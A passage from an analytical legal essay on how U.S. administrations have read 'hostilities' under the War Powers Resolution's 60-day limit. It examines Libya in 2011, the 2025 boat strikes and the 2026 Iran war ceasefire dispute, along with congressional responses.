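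The House report's definition also creates a practical problem. American troops have spent decades in South Korea facing an army that might attack them, which sounds like a state of confrontation with a clear danger of armed conflict. Hardly anyone thinks Congress meant to require a vote every 60 days to keep them there. The critics can avoid this problem because most of the disputed operations have involved actual shooting, so their argument does not rely on the broadest part of the definition.

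Critics can also point to later votes. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, notes that the 2019 Yemen resolution treated refueling Saudi-led coalition aircraft in flight as hostilities, and that the 2020 resolution treated the killing of Soleimani the same way. But the president vetoed both, and Congress passed them more than 45 years after the statute, so critics who dismiss the executive branch's 1975 letter as too late should be careful about relying on them.

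Finally, the critics argue from the law's purpose. Congress had watched the United States enter the Vietnam War gradually, and section 2(a) states that both branches should judge whether forces enter hostilities and whether they stay. A lawyer who excludes infrequent violence, low-risk strikes or self-defense from "hostilities" lets the president alone decide whether a conflict has become serious enough for Congress to vote on. The Cipher Brief finds it ironic that the Trump administration claimed a low-risk exception for the boat strikes, because the law was meant to cover a president starting and continuing a campaign on his own authority.

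The resolution's purpose is a limited guide to its meaning. In the 1973 debate, Representative Burke of Florida said the resolution would not have kept the country out of Vietnam, because Congress would probably have declared war in 1964 if Johnson had asked. He may well have been right about the vote, but under the resolution members would have had to take responsibility for it.

### Sections 2(c) and 8(a)(1)

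The critics' argument is weaker on section 2(c), which lists the circumstances in which a president may send forces into hostilities. The Senate had tied its reporting rules and deadline to a binding list, but House and Senate negotiators removed that link, writing that the resolution's later sections "are not dependent upon" the language of 2(c). *War Powers Act*, in the House's compilation Deschler's Precedents, cites this statement as support for reading the list as incomplete. According to Lawfare, Congress made no major objection when the executive branch adopted that reading. Finucane and Bridgeman instead base their case on sections 4 and 5, which impose explicit duties.

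Section 8(a)(1), the rule against treating an ordinary spending law as approval of a war, is much clearer. Bickel had told the Senate committee that funding a war is not consenting to it, because the president is already fighting by the time members vote on the money. He thought that paying for the war no more ratified it than paying the president's salary would. He said the Constitution does not let the president declare war subject to a veto "by failure to appropriate".

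OLC answered in the Kosovo opinion that an earlier Congress cannot dictate how a later one gives its approval. Goldsmith describes a broader pattern that also favors the executive. Over two centuries, Congress has paid for larger and more powerful forces, rarely restricted their use, and ended operations only a few times, as in Vietnam in 1973 and Somalia in 1993. Lawmakers who dislike a war but keep buying weapons for it weaken their own case, but a general willingness to maintain an air force is poor evidence that Congress approved a particular bombing campaign.

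The critics disagree about whether the resolution has been worth having. Finucane and Bridgeman call it a landmark and want Congress to strengthen it. Louis Fisher, who advised Congress on the separation of powers for decades, shares Ely's view of the framers. But in 1998 he and the political scientist David Gray Adler argued for repealing the resolution, because they thought it conceded up to 90 days of unilateral war that the Constitution had never allowed. Section 8(d) formally meets this objection by denying the president any new authority. But Krass used the 60-day limit to defend the Libya campaign, which came close to what Fisher had feared.

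## Whether one-sided strikes are "hostilities": Libya in 2011 and the boat strikes of 2025

In an opinion dated April 1, 2011, Krass explained why Obama could start bombing Libya without Congress's approval. Seven weeks later, Obama's lawyers had to decide whether the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit required him to stop. By then Libyan forces could do little to hurt Americans, so the answer depended on whether the limit applies when one side does nearly all the shooting.

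### Libya at the deadline

American forces began striking Libya on March 19, 2011, and Obama reported to Congress on March 21, which put the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit at May 20. According to the White House's *United States Activities in Libya* (2011), the United States did most of its fighting at the start, destroying air defenses and other military targets, and then handed the operation to NATO between March 31 and April 4. By mid-June, allies had flown three-quarters of the more than 10,000 sorties, while the United States was supplying nearly 70 percent of the coalition's intelligence capabilities and most of its refueling aircraft.

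The United States also kept attacking Libyan targets. Morrison (2011), in *Libya, "Hostilities," the Office of Legal Counsel, and the Process of Executive Branch Legal Interpretation*, quotes a June 21 newspaper count of about 60 American warplane strikes on Libyan air defenses and about 30 drone missile strikes on Libyan forces since the handover. The Washington Times (2011) put military spending at $715.9 million through June 3, more than half of it on munitions. The Lawrence Journal-World's *White House defends Libya mission* (2011) reported that officials expected the total to reach $1.1 billion by early September.

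The 60-day deadline passed on May 20 with no authorization and no withdrawal. The extra 30 days, which are only for withdrawing forces, would have run out on June 19, and NATO had just extended the operation for 90 days from June 27. In early June the House of Representatives gave Obama 14 days to explain, among other things, why he had not asked Congress for authorization. The White House replied on June 15 that he did not need it. It called American operations "distinct from the kind of 'hostilities'" that the 60-day provision covers, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *White House defends legality of Libya mission* (2011).

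### Koh's four factors

Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave senators the full argument on June 28 in his written testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (2011). He accepted that Congress can regulate and end uses of force. When Senator Richard Lugar asked whether the 1980 opinion upholding the 60-day limit still reflected the executive branch's views, Koh said yes in his written answers, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011). He argued only that the Libya operation did not amount to "hostilities," an ambiguous term whose meaning Congress and presidents had worked out case by case. He based this conclusion on four features of the operation, taken together.

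One of Koh's reasons was the limited mission. American forces were supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians, under a Security Council resolution written for that purpose, and Koh said no earlier dispute over "hostilities" had involved such circumstances. But the allies were plainly fighting, and Koh himself called American help "critical to the success of the mission." Lugar thought the operation had become "an all but declared campaign to drive Qadhafi from power." Ma accepts that working with allies suggests a narrow mission but does not think it is enough to keep American forces out of hostilities.

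Some critics argued that the supporting role itself triggered the 60-day limit, because section 8(c) of the resolution defines "introducing" armed forces to include assigning Americans to coordinate or accompany foreign forces that are in hostilities. Koh replied that this definition belongs to a separate reporting rule and does not start the 60-day limit. Otherwise, he said, Congress might have to pass a law to let a single American keep assisting a foreign army. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought Koh had arguably defeated the critics' argument.

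The limited exposure of American forces mattered most. No American had been killed or wounded, and Koh saw no active exchanges of fire and no threat of significant casualties. The statute's wording also suggested to him that Congress was mainly worried about danger to American troops, because the 60-day limit depends on the "introduction" of forces "into hostilities," while section 5(c) refers to forces "engaged in hostilities." This is a thin distinction, since an order to bomb a country's air defenses surely introduces the pilot into a fight, even an easy one. And if 60 strikes on Libya's air defenses were needed after the handover, someone thought those defenses could still threaten aircraft. Under the standard in the 1975 State and Defense Department letter, that threat could amount to imminent hostilities.

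Koh had a better answer about danger pay. The Pentagon was paying extra to service members who flew over Libya or served on ships within 110 nautical miles of its coast, which looked like an admission that there were hostilities. He pointed out that the Pentagon gave similar pay to forces in Greece, Indonesia and dozens of other countries where nobody seriously thought there were any.

Koh also considered the risk of escalation low. There were no American ground troops in Libya, and he saw no significant chance of major casualties, sustained combat or a conflict that spread geographically. Of his arguments, this one was most closely tied to the resolution's purpose of preventing another Vietnam. He argued that Libya was unlikely to become an entanglement that Congress was "practically powerless to end." But a president's veto can make Congress powerless whether or not there are troops on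 the ground. When Lugar asked him to identify the specific limits on the operation's duration, Koh repeated his four factors. None of them limits duration, which weakens his answer because the dispute is about a time limit.

The last factor was the limited military means. Koh compared Libya with Kosovo, where NATO flew more than 14,000 strike sorties in 78 days and American forces delivered over 23,000 weapons. The American effort in Libya after the handover was far smaller. But the comparison does not establish where hostilities begin, and Clinton's lawyers had defended the Kosovo campaign in 1999 by relying on a spending law, not on the meaning of "hostilities."

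Koh did not claim that any of these features was enough on its own. If one had been missing or had been present to a different degree, he wrote, "a different legal conclusion might have been drawn."

Koh's precedents were uneven. He cited Lebanon and Grenada in 1983 and Somalia in 1993. Americans died in combat in all three, and the administrations still did not apply the 60-day rule. But Congress had rejected Reagan's view of Lebanon by statute, and the fighting in Grenada ended long before 60 days. Somalia supports Koh better, because the State Department told Congress that year that "intermittent military engagements" did not require withdrawal. Koh also borrowed Harmon's phrase "full military engagements," but Harmon had used it to exclude sporadic attacks on American troops from "hostilities," not a campaign of American airstrikes.

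Koh quoted leaders of both parties, including House Speaker John Boehner and Senator John Kerry, who had said in June that Obama was within the law. According to Savage, Boehner thought the 60-day limit was unconstitutional anyway, so his opinion is weak evidence about the meaning of "hostilities." Kerry said that Americans were refueling aircraft and supporting NATO, but he did not mention the missiles. Koh ended by asking senators to pass a resolution, sponsored by Kerry and ten others, that would have authorized the operation, but Congress never passed it.

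### How Obama chose among his lawyers

By the time Koh testified, newspapers had reported that the government's most authoritative lawyers disagreed with him. According to the press account that Morrison quotes, OLC, then run by Krass, had concluded that sustained American support for the campaign, including the drone strikes, amounted to hostilities. Attorney General Eric Holder and Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's general counsel, backed her. As Lawfare summarized the reporting, Krass and Johnson advised Obama that he had to end the mission or scale it back after May 20.

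In a talk summarized in Lawfare's *Liveblogging Session 7*, Savage said that OLC's head and Johnson thought the United States would no longer be in hostilities if it stopped firing missiles. On that view, Obama could have kept supplying intelligence and fuel while the allies did the bombing. The internal dispute was therefore about the lethal part of the American contribution, which was a small part of the whole.

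Savage writes that Obama had operational reasons to let American fighters and drones keep firing, and that Congress seemed unable or unwilling to authorize the campaign. Obama could have continued it by declaring the 60-day limit unconstitutional, but he and his legal team did not want theirs to be the first administration to do so. Koh and Bob Bauer, the White House counsel, offered a way to continue without making that claim.

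The procedure was also unusual. OLC normally collects the agencies' views itself before answering. This time, according to the press reports, the White House told the agencies' lawyers to send their views to Bauer, who passed them to Obama. The president then chose Koh's analysis, and OLC issued no formal opinion.

Morrison, a law professor at Columbia, thought this was clearly a question for OLC. It concerned presidential power, it was bound to be controversial, and the administration had already relied on the office's advice about starting the campaign. He accepted that a president may lawfully overrule OLC, but he objected that the White House seemed to have treated its answer as one recommendation among several. Other agencies' lawyers may properly look for the best defense of what their client wants to do, but OLC may not. If presidents routinely prefer the more convenient answer, Morrison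 argued, OLC will start to shade its advice so that people keep asking for it. He was careful about the facts because the accounts presumably came from officials with their own agendas.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule saw nothing wrong with what Obama did. In their view, as Morrison reports it, OLC's job is to supply a legal justification for the president's important policies, and when it declines, he can treat it as "just another adviser." Morrison's counterexample came from the George W. Bush administration, when Justice Department leaders refused to certify a surveillance program they considered illegal. The White House accepted changes only when much of the department's leadership was ready to resign. Executive branch lawyers can evidently restrain a president sometimes, but when OLC apparently objected over Libya, Obama found another lawyer who approved.

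The "executive branch's interpretation" is therefore less stable than the phrase suggests. The president was the final interpreter of a limit on his own power, and he could choose among readings after seeing which would let him continue the Libya operation. Nobody outside the executive branch had to approve his choice. The choice also had lasting effects. OLC's reported view left no published opinion for a later administration to withdraw, while Koh's testimony was public and detailed, and Ma traces the executive branch's current standard for "hostilities" to it.

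### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, American forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs from Venezuela, killing 11 people. Trump reported the strike to Congress on September 4, so the 60-day limit fell on November 3. In October the strikes spread to the eastern Pacific. By early November there had been about 15 strikes, which had killed more than 60 people. Just before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, told a group of lawmakers that the operation did not amount to hostilities. The strikes continued, and by the end of the year they numbered more than 30 and had killed more than 100 people.

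The administration argued that the strikes were not "hostilities" because the people on the boats could not shoot back. Officials said that drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, and that the ships were too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. The Cipher Brief's *Trump's Latest Military Campaign Tests the Limits of Presidential War Powers* describes this as building on the Obama administration's interpretation. That description is fair but incomplete, because the new argument relied almost entirely on one of Koh's four factors.

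| Koh's factor | Libya after the handover to NATO | Boat strikes to early November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mission | Supporting role in a NATO operation under a UN resolution | American operation with no UN mandate |
| Limited exposure of US forces | No casualties; some risk to aircrews from air defenses | No casualties; almost no risk from the targets |
| Limited risk of escalation | No ground troops; fighting confined to Libya | No ground troops; strikes spread to a second ocean amid a naval buildup near Venezuela |
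| Limited military means | About 90 American strikes in eleven weeks | About 15 strikes in nine weeks |

The administration could fairly say that it did better than Obama on two of the four factors, since the boats posed less danger than Libya's air defenses and American forces fired far less often. But American forces were not playing a supporting role or acting under an international mandate, as they had in Libya. Koh had listed an "expanding geographical scope" among the signs of escalation, and the strikes had already spread from one ocean to another. Two months after the deadline, American forces attacked Venezuela itself and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro. That operation had its own legal justification, and Gaiser could not be sure in early November that it would happen, but it makes a low estimate of the risk of escalation look optimistic.

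To guard against one use of his theory, Koh had also told senators that he was not advocating indifference to the loss of non-American lives, and he argued that the greatest threat to Libyan civilians came from Qadhafi. That argument does not apply to the boat strikes, because the crews faced no comparable threat from anyone else.

The government's own reporting practice also weakens the argument that one-sided strikes are not hostilities. FCNL points out that presidents sent Congress 48-hour reports on the 1998 strikes in Afghanistan and Sudan, the 2016 strikes on Houthi facilities in Yemen, and the 2017 and 2018 strikes on Syria, all of which posed minimal risk to American forces. It takes these reports as confirmation that such attacks are hostilities. That inference is slightly too strong, because presidents rarely say which paragraph of section 4(a) they are reporting under. But the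 two paragraphs that don't mention hostilities concern deployments to foreign countries, and a strike on a boat in international waters fits neither. So if the statute required Trump's report of September 4 at all, it did so because the strike involved hostilities or the imminent threat of them. The administration's lawyers can answer that he reported as a courtesy, since presidents habitually describe their reports as "consistent with" the resolution, which does not concede that it required them.

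The Cipher Brief objects that low-risk operations can lead to larger wars. American involvement in Vietnam began with advisers and moved on to limited combat and supposedly low-risk air operations. Between 1964 and 1967, the number of troops rose from about 25,000 to almost 500,000. On this account, Congress wanted a vote at the early, apparently safe stage because ending a war is much harder than preventing one. Not every small operation grows, and the Libya campaign ended in October 2011 without American ground combat. But the president's lawyers have to guess whether an operation will grow, and if they wrongly guess that it won't, they postpone the vote until it is least likely to matter.

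### An armed conflict without hostilities

Both administrations said that the United States was in an armed conflict but denied that it was in hostilities. The 1973 House report treated "hostilities" as the broader term, so any armed conflict should also count as hostilities. Lugar noticed this problem in 2011 and asked Koh whether American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya.

Koh answered that they were, "for purposes of international law." He argued that in international law, the existence of an "armed conflict" determines which rules govern the fighting, such as those on who may be attacked. Whether there are "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution depends instead on the circumstances of an operation, particularly the dangers that American forces can expect. Lugar then asked whether people who gave the Taliban the kind of help that the United States was giving NATO, such as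 refueling and intelligence, would be taking a direct part in hostilities. Koh replied that this depended heavily on the facts, and that lawyers had not generally used the concept of direct participation to interpret the resolution.

A word can mean different things in two bodies of law, and Koh was right that the House report did not precisely define "hostilities" or "armed conflict." But his argument required "hostilities" to be the narrower term, and the only comparison in the drafting history describes it as broader. Chesney thought the testimony struggled with this argument, and he seems right.

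The contradiction is worse for the boat strikes. In Libya, the United States was bombing a national army during a civil war, and acknowledging an armed conflict mainly meant that American forces had to obey the laws of war. In the fall of 2025, the Trump administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and it used that claim to justify killing suspected smugglers whom the Coast Guard would ordinarily have stopped and arrested. Yet it also maintained that the strikes were not "hostilities", so that they could continue past the War Powers Resolution's November 3 deadline.

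The administration's lawyers could give Koh's answer, that one body of law regulates how force is used and the other protects American troops from presidents who put them in danger. That answer is logically coherent, though OLC's memo on the strikes was still secret.

### Weapons with no one aboard

The drone strikes were a small part of the Libya campaign, but they raise the harder question for the future. Koh combined four factors. If lawyers keep only one of them, the exposure of American forces, a president could run a campaign of any length from a safe distance without reaching the 60-day limit. Whether a long campaign required a vote in Congress would then depend on how good the target's air defenses were.

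The Obama administration did not need a narrow reading of "hostilities" for its drone program elsewhere. Lugar raised the suggestion that officials were reluctant to call drone strikes hostilities because this might constrain operations against al-Qaeda, including in Somalia. Koh replied that Congress's 2001 authorization covered al-Qaeda and associated forces and satisfied the War Powers Resolution. The narrow reading matters only where Congress has not authorized force, as in Libya and the 2025 boat strikes.

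A defender of that reading can argue that the 1973 Congress was worried about American casualties, which a war fought by machines does not produce. Koh made the first point, which has some basis in the history. FCNL answers that the Constitution never made the president's power to use force depend on how many Americans were likely to be hurt. Congress also had reason to worry in 1973 about retaliation and commitments it had not chosen, and these are easier to overlook at the start of a war when the weapons keep Americans safe.

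Ma would count as hostilities any situation in which American troops use lethal force or are subject to it. To decide whether hostilities are continuing, though, she looks for regular force or a risk of sustained violence. Her definition would cover an operator who fires a drone from a ship beyond the enemy's reach. A single missile strike would not force a vote, because it would end long before the time limit. The American strikes in Libya and the boat strikes would both have counted as hostilities on the day their deadlines passed.

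## Whether a ceasefire stops the clock: the Iran war of 2026

Koh argued in 2011 that the fighting in Libya was too limited to count as hostilities. That argument would have been hard to make about the first weeks of the Iran war, when the United States was bombing a large country that was firing missiles back. The Trump administration argued instead that the hostilities had ended before the 60-day limit. When the bombing resumed in July, the administration sent Congress a new report, which appeared to start another 60-day period.

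This intermittent-hostilities argument is sensible in some cases. If American forces raid a militia camp in January and another in June, few people would think that the 60-day limit had run out in March. Section 5(b) requires the president to stop using force, and a president who really has stopped has obeyed it. But it is hard to tell whether hostilities have ended or only paused, particularly when the president's own lawyers make that judgment.

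### Separate reports for one conflict

In 1987 the Reagan administration put American flags on Kuwaiti oil tankers in the Persian Gulf to deter Iranian attacks. American and Iranian forces then clashed repeatedly over at least ten months, in what became known as the tanker war. Reagan reported clashes to Congress one at a time, sometimes adding that he considered the matter closed. In Just Security, Finucane and Bridgeman argue that this method, which Finucane calls "salami slicing," let the executive branch stop the 60-day clock after each exchange of fire and reset it at the next.

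The United States later described the same clashes differently to the International Court of Justice, in a case about its attacks on Iranian oil platforms. American lawyers argued that the court should judge whether those attacks were proportionate to a "recurring pattern of attacks" by Iran, not only to the most recent one. That argument fits awkwardly with the position taken in Washington that the clashes were closed incidents, although the two positions answered different legal questions.

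Obama's reports on the Islamic State in 2014 followed the same method. Finucane and Bridgeman think the first ones were a good-faith effort to describe separate operations, since relieving the siege of Mount Sinjar and protecting the Mosul Dam were different missions. As the reports became almost weekly, they showed that the strikes were turning into a continuing campaign. About a month after the first strikes, the administration switched to arguing that Congress had already authorized them in 2001, so it never had to rely on the separate reports to get past a 60-day limit.

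Biden used the argument for strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. Between October 2023 and January 2024, he sent Congress a separate report on each set of retaliatory strikes. His case was fairly good, because each set responded to attacks on American troops and then stopped. But the militias kept attacking, and after several rounds another was predictable.

As Anderson points out, earlier administrations generally reserved this argument for operations they could plausibly present as independent of one another, with no clear expectation of more fighting. They also filed a new report each time. Trump did neither in the spring of 2026.

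### From the first strikes to the May 1 letter

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Trump announced "precision strikes" in his March 2 report. By early May the war had killed 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran. Finucane and Bridgeman considered it the most significant unauthorized military action since Korea.

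Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire on April 7, day 38, and later extended it. On April 13 the United States began blockading Iranian ports. Six days later the destroyer *Spruance* fired several rounds into the engine room of an Iranian ship, the *Touska*, and Marines boarded and seized it. American forces held its crew until May 3.

Shortly before the 60-day limit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire." Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter to Trump replying that the blockade was itself a form of hostilities and that both sides had continued to use lethal force.

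Trump sent his own letter to the leaders of both houses on May 1, the day the time limit expired. Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter* (2026) quotes his claim that there had been "no exchange of fire" between American forces and Iran since April 7. He concluded that the hostilities that began on February 28 had "terminated." Presidents don't usually admit that hostilities have begun, and his admission made it very hard to argue later that the March report had never started the clock. Trump also wrote that the threat from Iran "remains significant" and that the military was adjusting its forces in response. He told an audience in Florida the same day that "we're in a war."

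### Whether more fighting was imminent

A ceasefire can stop the fighting but leave forces in situations where, in the statute's words, "imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances." This is the main reason Goldsmith gives in Executive Functions for calling Trump's interpretation wrong, though "not crazy." Anderson makes the same objection.

The executive branch's own definition, from 1975, treats a "serious risk from hostile fire" as imminent hostilities, and American sailors off the Iranian coast seemed to face that risk on May 1. A blockade works only if ships' crews believe that the navy will fire on them, and by then American forces had turned back 45 commercial vessels and disabled one. The American force in the region had grown since the ceasefire. On April 19, Trump had threatened to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran if it did not make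 a deal.

Trump's claim that there had been no exchange of fire depended on the word "exchange." The *Spruance* had fired on the *Touska*, but the published accounts do not mention anyone firing back. Goldsmith calls the claim "highly misleading." Finucane and Bridgeman go further, arguing that American forces had been in hostilities since April 7 even under the executive branch's narrow definition. They also note that OLC itself has described a blockade as "a belligerent act." A defender of the claim could answer, as Koh did over Libya, that an act of war under international law need not amount to hostilities under the statute. But enforcing a blockade by gunfire looks very much like a situation in which hostilities are imminent.

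Events in the days after the letter supported this view. On May 4 the United States began Project Freedom, an operation to protect commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, with 15,000 service members assigned to support it. American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles that day and destroyed six speedboats. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged on May 5 that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. He called the attacks "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations," but the statute sets a much lower threshold. Although Anderson places these attacks in the first two days of Project Freedom, after Trump had sent his letter, they are still good evidence of what was imminent three days earlier.

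Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reported on May 1 that the administration also planned to reset the clock if the fighting resumed. That plan is in tension with a letter announcing that hostilities were over. It does not prove that anyone thought a new round was imminent, since governments prepare for many things they do not expect.

Anderson also argues that the administration did not follow its own theory. Hegseth called Project Freedom "separate and distinct" from the February campaign. If the blockade was separate too, Trump owed Congress a report on it by April 15, and the blockade's 60-day limit would have fallen on June 14. He sent no such report, at least publicly. If the blockade was part of the war he reported on March 2, the original 60-day clock was still running on May 1.

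Officials had a partial legal defense for Project Freedom. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there would be no shooting "unless we're shot at first," which recalls the argument that forces defending themselves have not been "introduced" into hostilities. That argument does not cover the blockade, which the United States started.

### The best case for the administration

A defender of Trump's position could cite section 5(b), which requires the president to terminate the use of forces "with respect to which such report was submitted." The March 2 report concerned strikes on Iran, which had stopped by April 7 and had not resumed by May 1. On this reading, Trump had ended the use of force he reported, and the blockade was a separate use. The argument is respectable, but it implies that the blockade needed its own report, which Trump had not submitted.

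The defender could add that the critics' view of imminence would make some limits impossible to satisfy. Many ceasefires leave hostile forces facing each other, sometimes for decades, as in Korea. If the danger of renewed fighting always kept the clock running, a president could comply only by leaving the region or winning a vote in Congress, even during a truce. The statute's phrase "clearly indicated" also ought to exclude a war that is only possible.

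Goldsmith finds some support for the administration in the tanker war. The Reagan administration apparently concluded that escorting tankers did not involve actual or imminent hostilities, although mines had damaged American-flagged ships and fighting was taking place nearby. The Libya precedent also helps the administration a little, since the United States did less shooting during the ceasefire than in the Libya campaign, which Koh said did not amount to hostilities.

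Resetting the clock after a ceasefire creates a worse incentive than giving the president no extra time. With a reset, he could fight for 59 days, pause for a few weeks, and fight for 59 more. If a ceasefire on day 38 gives him no extra time, he does have less reason to accept one, and may prefer to keep bombing until the limit arrives.

These points would justify treating a settled peace as the end of hostilities, and Goldsmith accepts that a peace agreement followed by a drawdown of forces would have stopped the clock. But the April truce was only a few weeks old when the time limit arrived, and the United States was still enforcing a blockade and sending more forces. The Reagan precedent is also weaker than it looks because, as Goldsmith observes, it concerned whether to file a report at all, and both the American presence and the threats were larger in 2026. He concludes that the administration's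 position is "so large a legal stretch as to be wrong," but he finds it hard to say whether it is a bigger stretch than some earlier ones.

The administration had other possible arguments, but none was very promising. Anderson doubts that anyone could describe a war of this size as a limited, low-risk air operation like the one in Libya. Officials in Trump's first term had suggested that the 2001 authorization might cover Iran because of old contacts between Iran and members of al-Qaeda, but they did not rely on it even for the strike on Soleimani. They did cite the 2002 Iraq authorization for that strike, but Congress repealed it in late 2025.

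### The concurrent resolution of June 23

Some Republicans became more willing to oppose the war because it had passed the 60-day limit. In April the House had rejected a concurrent resolution by 213 to 214, and the Senate had rejected a joint resolution by 47 to 50. Susan Collins of Maine changed sides for the Senate vote, citing the 60-day limit. On June 3 the House passed H. Con. Res. 86 by 215 to 208, and the Senate agreed to it on June 23.

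H. Con. Res. 86 used "remove," the verb in section 5(c), and that choice mattered. According to Anderson, the House had passed three earlier resolutions under section 5(c), on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and all of them stalled in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The last two apparently stalled because the House had not used that verb.

Trump kept the forces in place, and he had a simple legal justification in *Chadha* and OLC's long-standing view that section 5(c) is unconstitutional. Neither house was close to the two-thirds needed to override his veto of a joint resolution. The administration could also argue that some of its deployments fell under the concurrent resolution's exception for defense against imminent attack.

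The administration could also argue that the July strikes began a new war and that Congress had voted in June to end the old one. The wording of the June measure does not support this, since it directs removal from "hostilities against the Islamic Republic of Iran" without limiting them to a particular round of fighting.

Anderson argues that the resolution has legal effects even if it doesn't bind the president. OLC's argument from historical practice depends on Congress having acquiesced in presidents' actions, and a vote of both houses to end a war is plainly not acquiescence. Executive branch lawyers also can't easily dismiss the vote as nonbinding, because they cite nonbinding measures that favor the president, as Dellinger did over Haiti. But Dellinger gave a less favorable measure on Bosnia only a footnote, and a future OLC opinion may treat the Iran resolution the same way.

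The resolution also affects which of Jackson's three categories the president falls into. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* argues that Trump was already in the third category, where presidential power is weakest, because he was violating the 60-day limit, and that the June vote removed any doubt. The vote matters most if the administration is right that the limit does not apply, because its lawyers can no longer argue, as they could before June 23, that Congress has taken no position on the war and that the president is therefore in the middle category.

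One reasonable objection is that if a concurrent resolution can take away power the president would otherwise have, Congress may be doing indirectly what *Chadha* forbids. But Jackson counted Congress's implied will as well as its laws, and the Supreme Court has looked well beyond statutes to find that will. In *Noel Canning* it considered committee reports, floor debates and resolutions of a single house. The June resolution probably could not order Trump to withdraw, but it probably did weaken his claim to have had the power to continue without Congress.

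### A second 60 days

Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran on June 17. According to Al-Monitor's *Trump sends Congress formal notice Iran conflict has resumed* (2026), he then accused Iran of violating the memorandum by attacking commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. He ordered new strikes on July 7 and reinstated the blockade on July 13.

This time Trump sent Congress a report, which O'Brien, Shane and Satter (2026) describe in *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran*. In the letter, dated July 10, he wrote that American forces "remain postured to take further action." They and other journalists understood it to start another 60-day period. Later in July, senators of both parties questioned the administration about whether it was restarting the deadline to get around Congress, according to IANS's *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026).

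Hegseth had said in the spring that a ceasefire "pauses or stops" the clock, but pausing and stopping lead to different deadlines. If the clock paused, the 36 days between the March 2 report and the April 7 ceasefire would still count, leaving 24 more once the strikes resumed. If it stopped, a new clock would start from July 9, when the report on the July 7 strikes was due.

| Effect of the ceasefire on the clock | Days left on July 7 | 60-day limit |
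|---|---|---|
| None | None; the limit had passed | May 1 |
| Pauses it | 24 | July 31 |
| Ends it, so that new strikes start another | A full 60, counted from July 9 | September 7 |

The administration had a stronger argument in July that a new clock had started than it had in May that the war had ended. The two governments had signed an agreement, and Trump had evidently lifted the blockade, since he later reinstated it. He also filed a new report, as earlier presidents had done. But the agreement had lasted only 20 days, and Trump justified the new strikes by accusing Iran of breaking the terms meant to end the first round of fighting, which makes the strikes look like a continuation of the same war.

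The reset also rewards a president for missing the first limit. If the critics are right about the blockade, Trump should have stopped using force by May 1. He did not reach even a temporary settlement until 47 days later. Under the administration's theory, that settlement gave him another 60 days, and nothing in the theory would prevent him from repeating the process.

### The war after the second limit

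The latest of these deadlines passed on September 7, and the war went on. It is unclear what legal theory the administration relied on after that. ABC7 Los Angeles' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026), an Associated Press report published nine days later, does not mention the new deadline or explain why it did not apply. It describes missile strikes that were "on-again, off-again." If each lull ended one set of hostilities, the fighting might never reach the time limit, although an administration that followed the tanker war precedent would still have to report each new round.

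By then the House had voted again, 220 to 204 on September 15, to end the war. Seven Republicans joined the Democrats, up from four in the earlier votes. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the war had cost more than $38 billion through August 1.

The Senate majority was less durable. ABC7 Los Angeles reports that Republican senators reversed course the day after their June vote, when Trump berated them at a closed-door lunch. The Senate rejected another war powers resolution on September 24, with four Republicans in favor and one Democrat against, according to ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026). The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) reports that another vote failed on November 19, by 48 to 51.

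Trump told an interviewer on November 24 that the war was "funded" through January, when Democrats take control of Congress. His lawyers could use OLC's Kosovo opinion to turn this remark into a legal argument. The Delaware Dispatch cites Republican senators who thought Democrats might agree to replace munitions used in the war while refusing to pay for more combat. Congress would have to write that distinction into the bill.

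In early December, peace talks had stalled, the blockade was in force, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. An American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. The US military preliminarily found that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake after Iran launched drones and missiles toward American forces and commercial ships. Iran's attack posed a serious risk from hostile fire under the definition the executive branch wrote in 1975.

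A court could still decide whether the ceasefire stopped the clock. Anderson thinks this is unlikely, but less unlikely than it used to be, partly because the Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) that judges should decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. Plaintiffs would also need standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. Individual members of Congress usually lack it. Service members sent to fight have a stronger claim to it, but they may fear that suing would hurt their careers, and the military can end a case by reassigning them. Anderson suggests that states might sue over costs such as the tuition their universities must refund when students are called up.

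NIAC Action, the advocacy group that sued in September, would have to overcome the same obstacle. A judge could also decide its constitutional claim without interpreting the 60-day limit. The June resolution should help any plaintiff show the kind of impasse between Congress and the president that courts have looked for, but the government can answer that the Senate has since voted twice against ending the war.

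## Whether the opinions restrain presidents

The Iran war outlasted two 60-day limits, which suggests that presidents get permission from their lawyers more often than they accept limits from them. But lawyers may affect which operations a president chooses and how he conducts them. That influence is harder to see, because the best evidence would be abandoned or revised plans.

### A test with no known refusal

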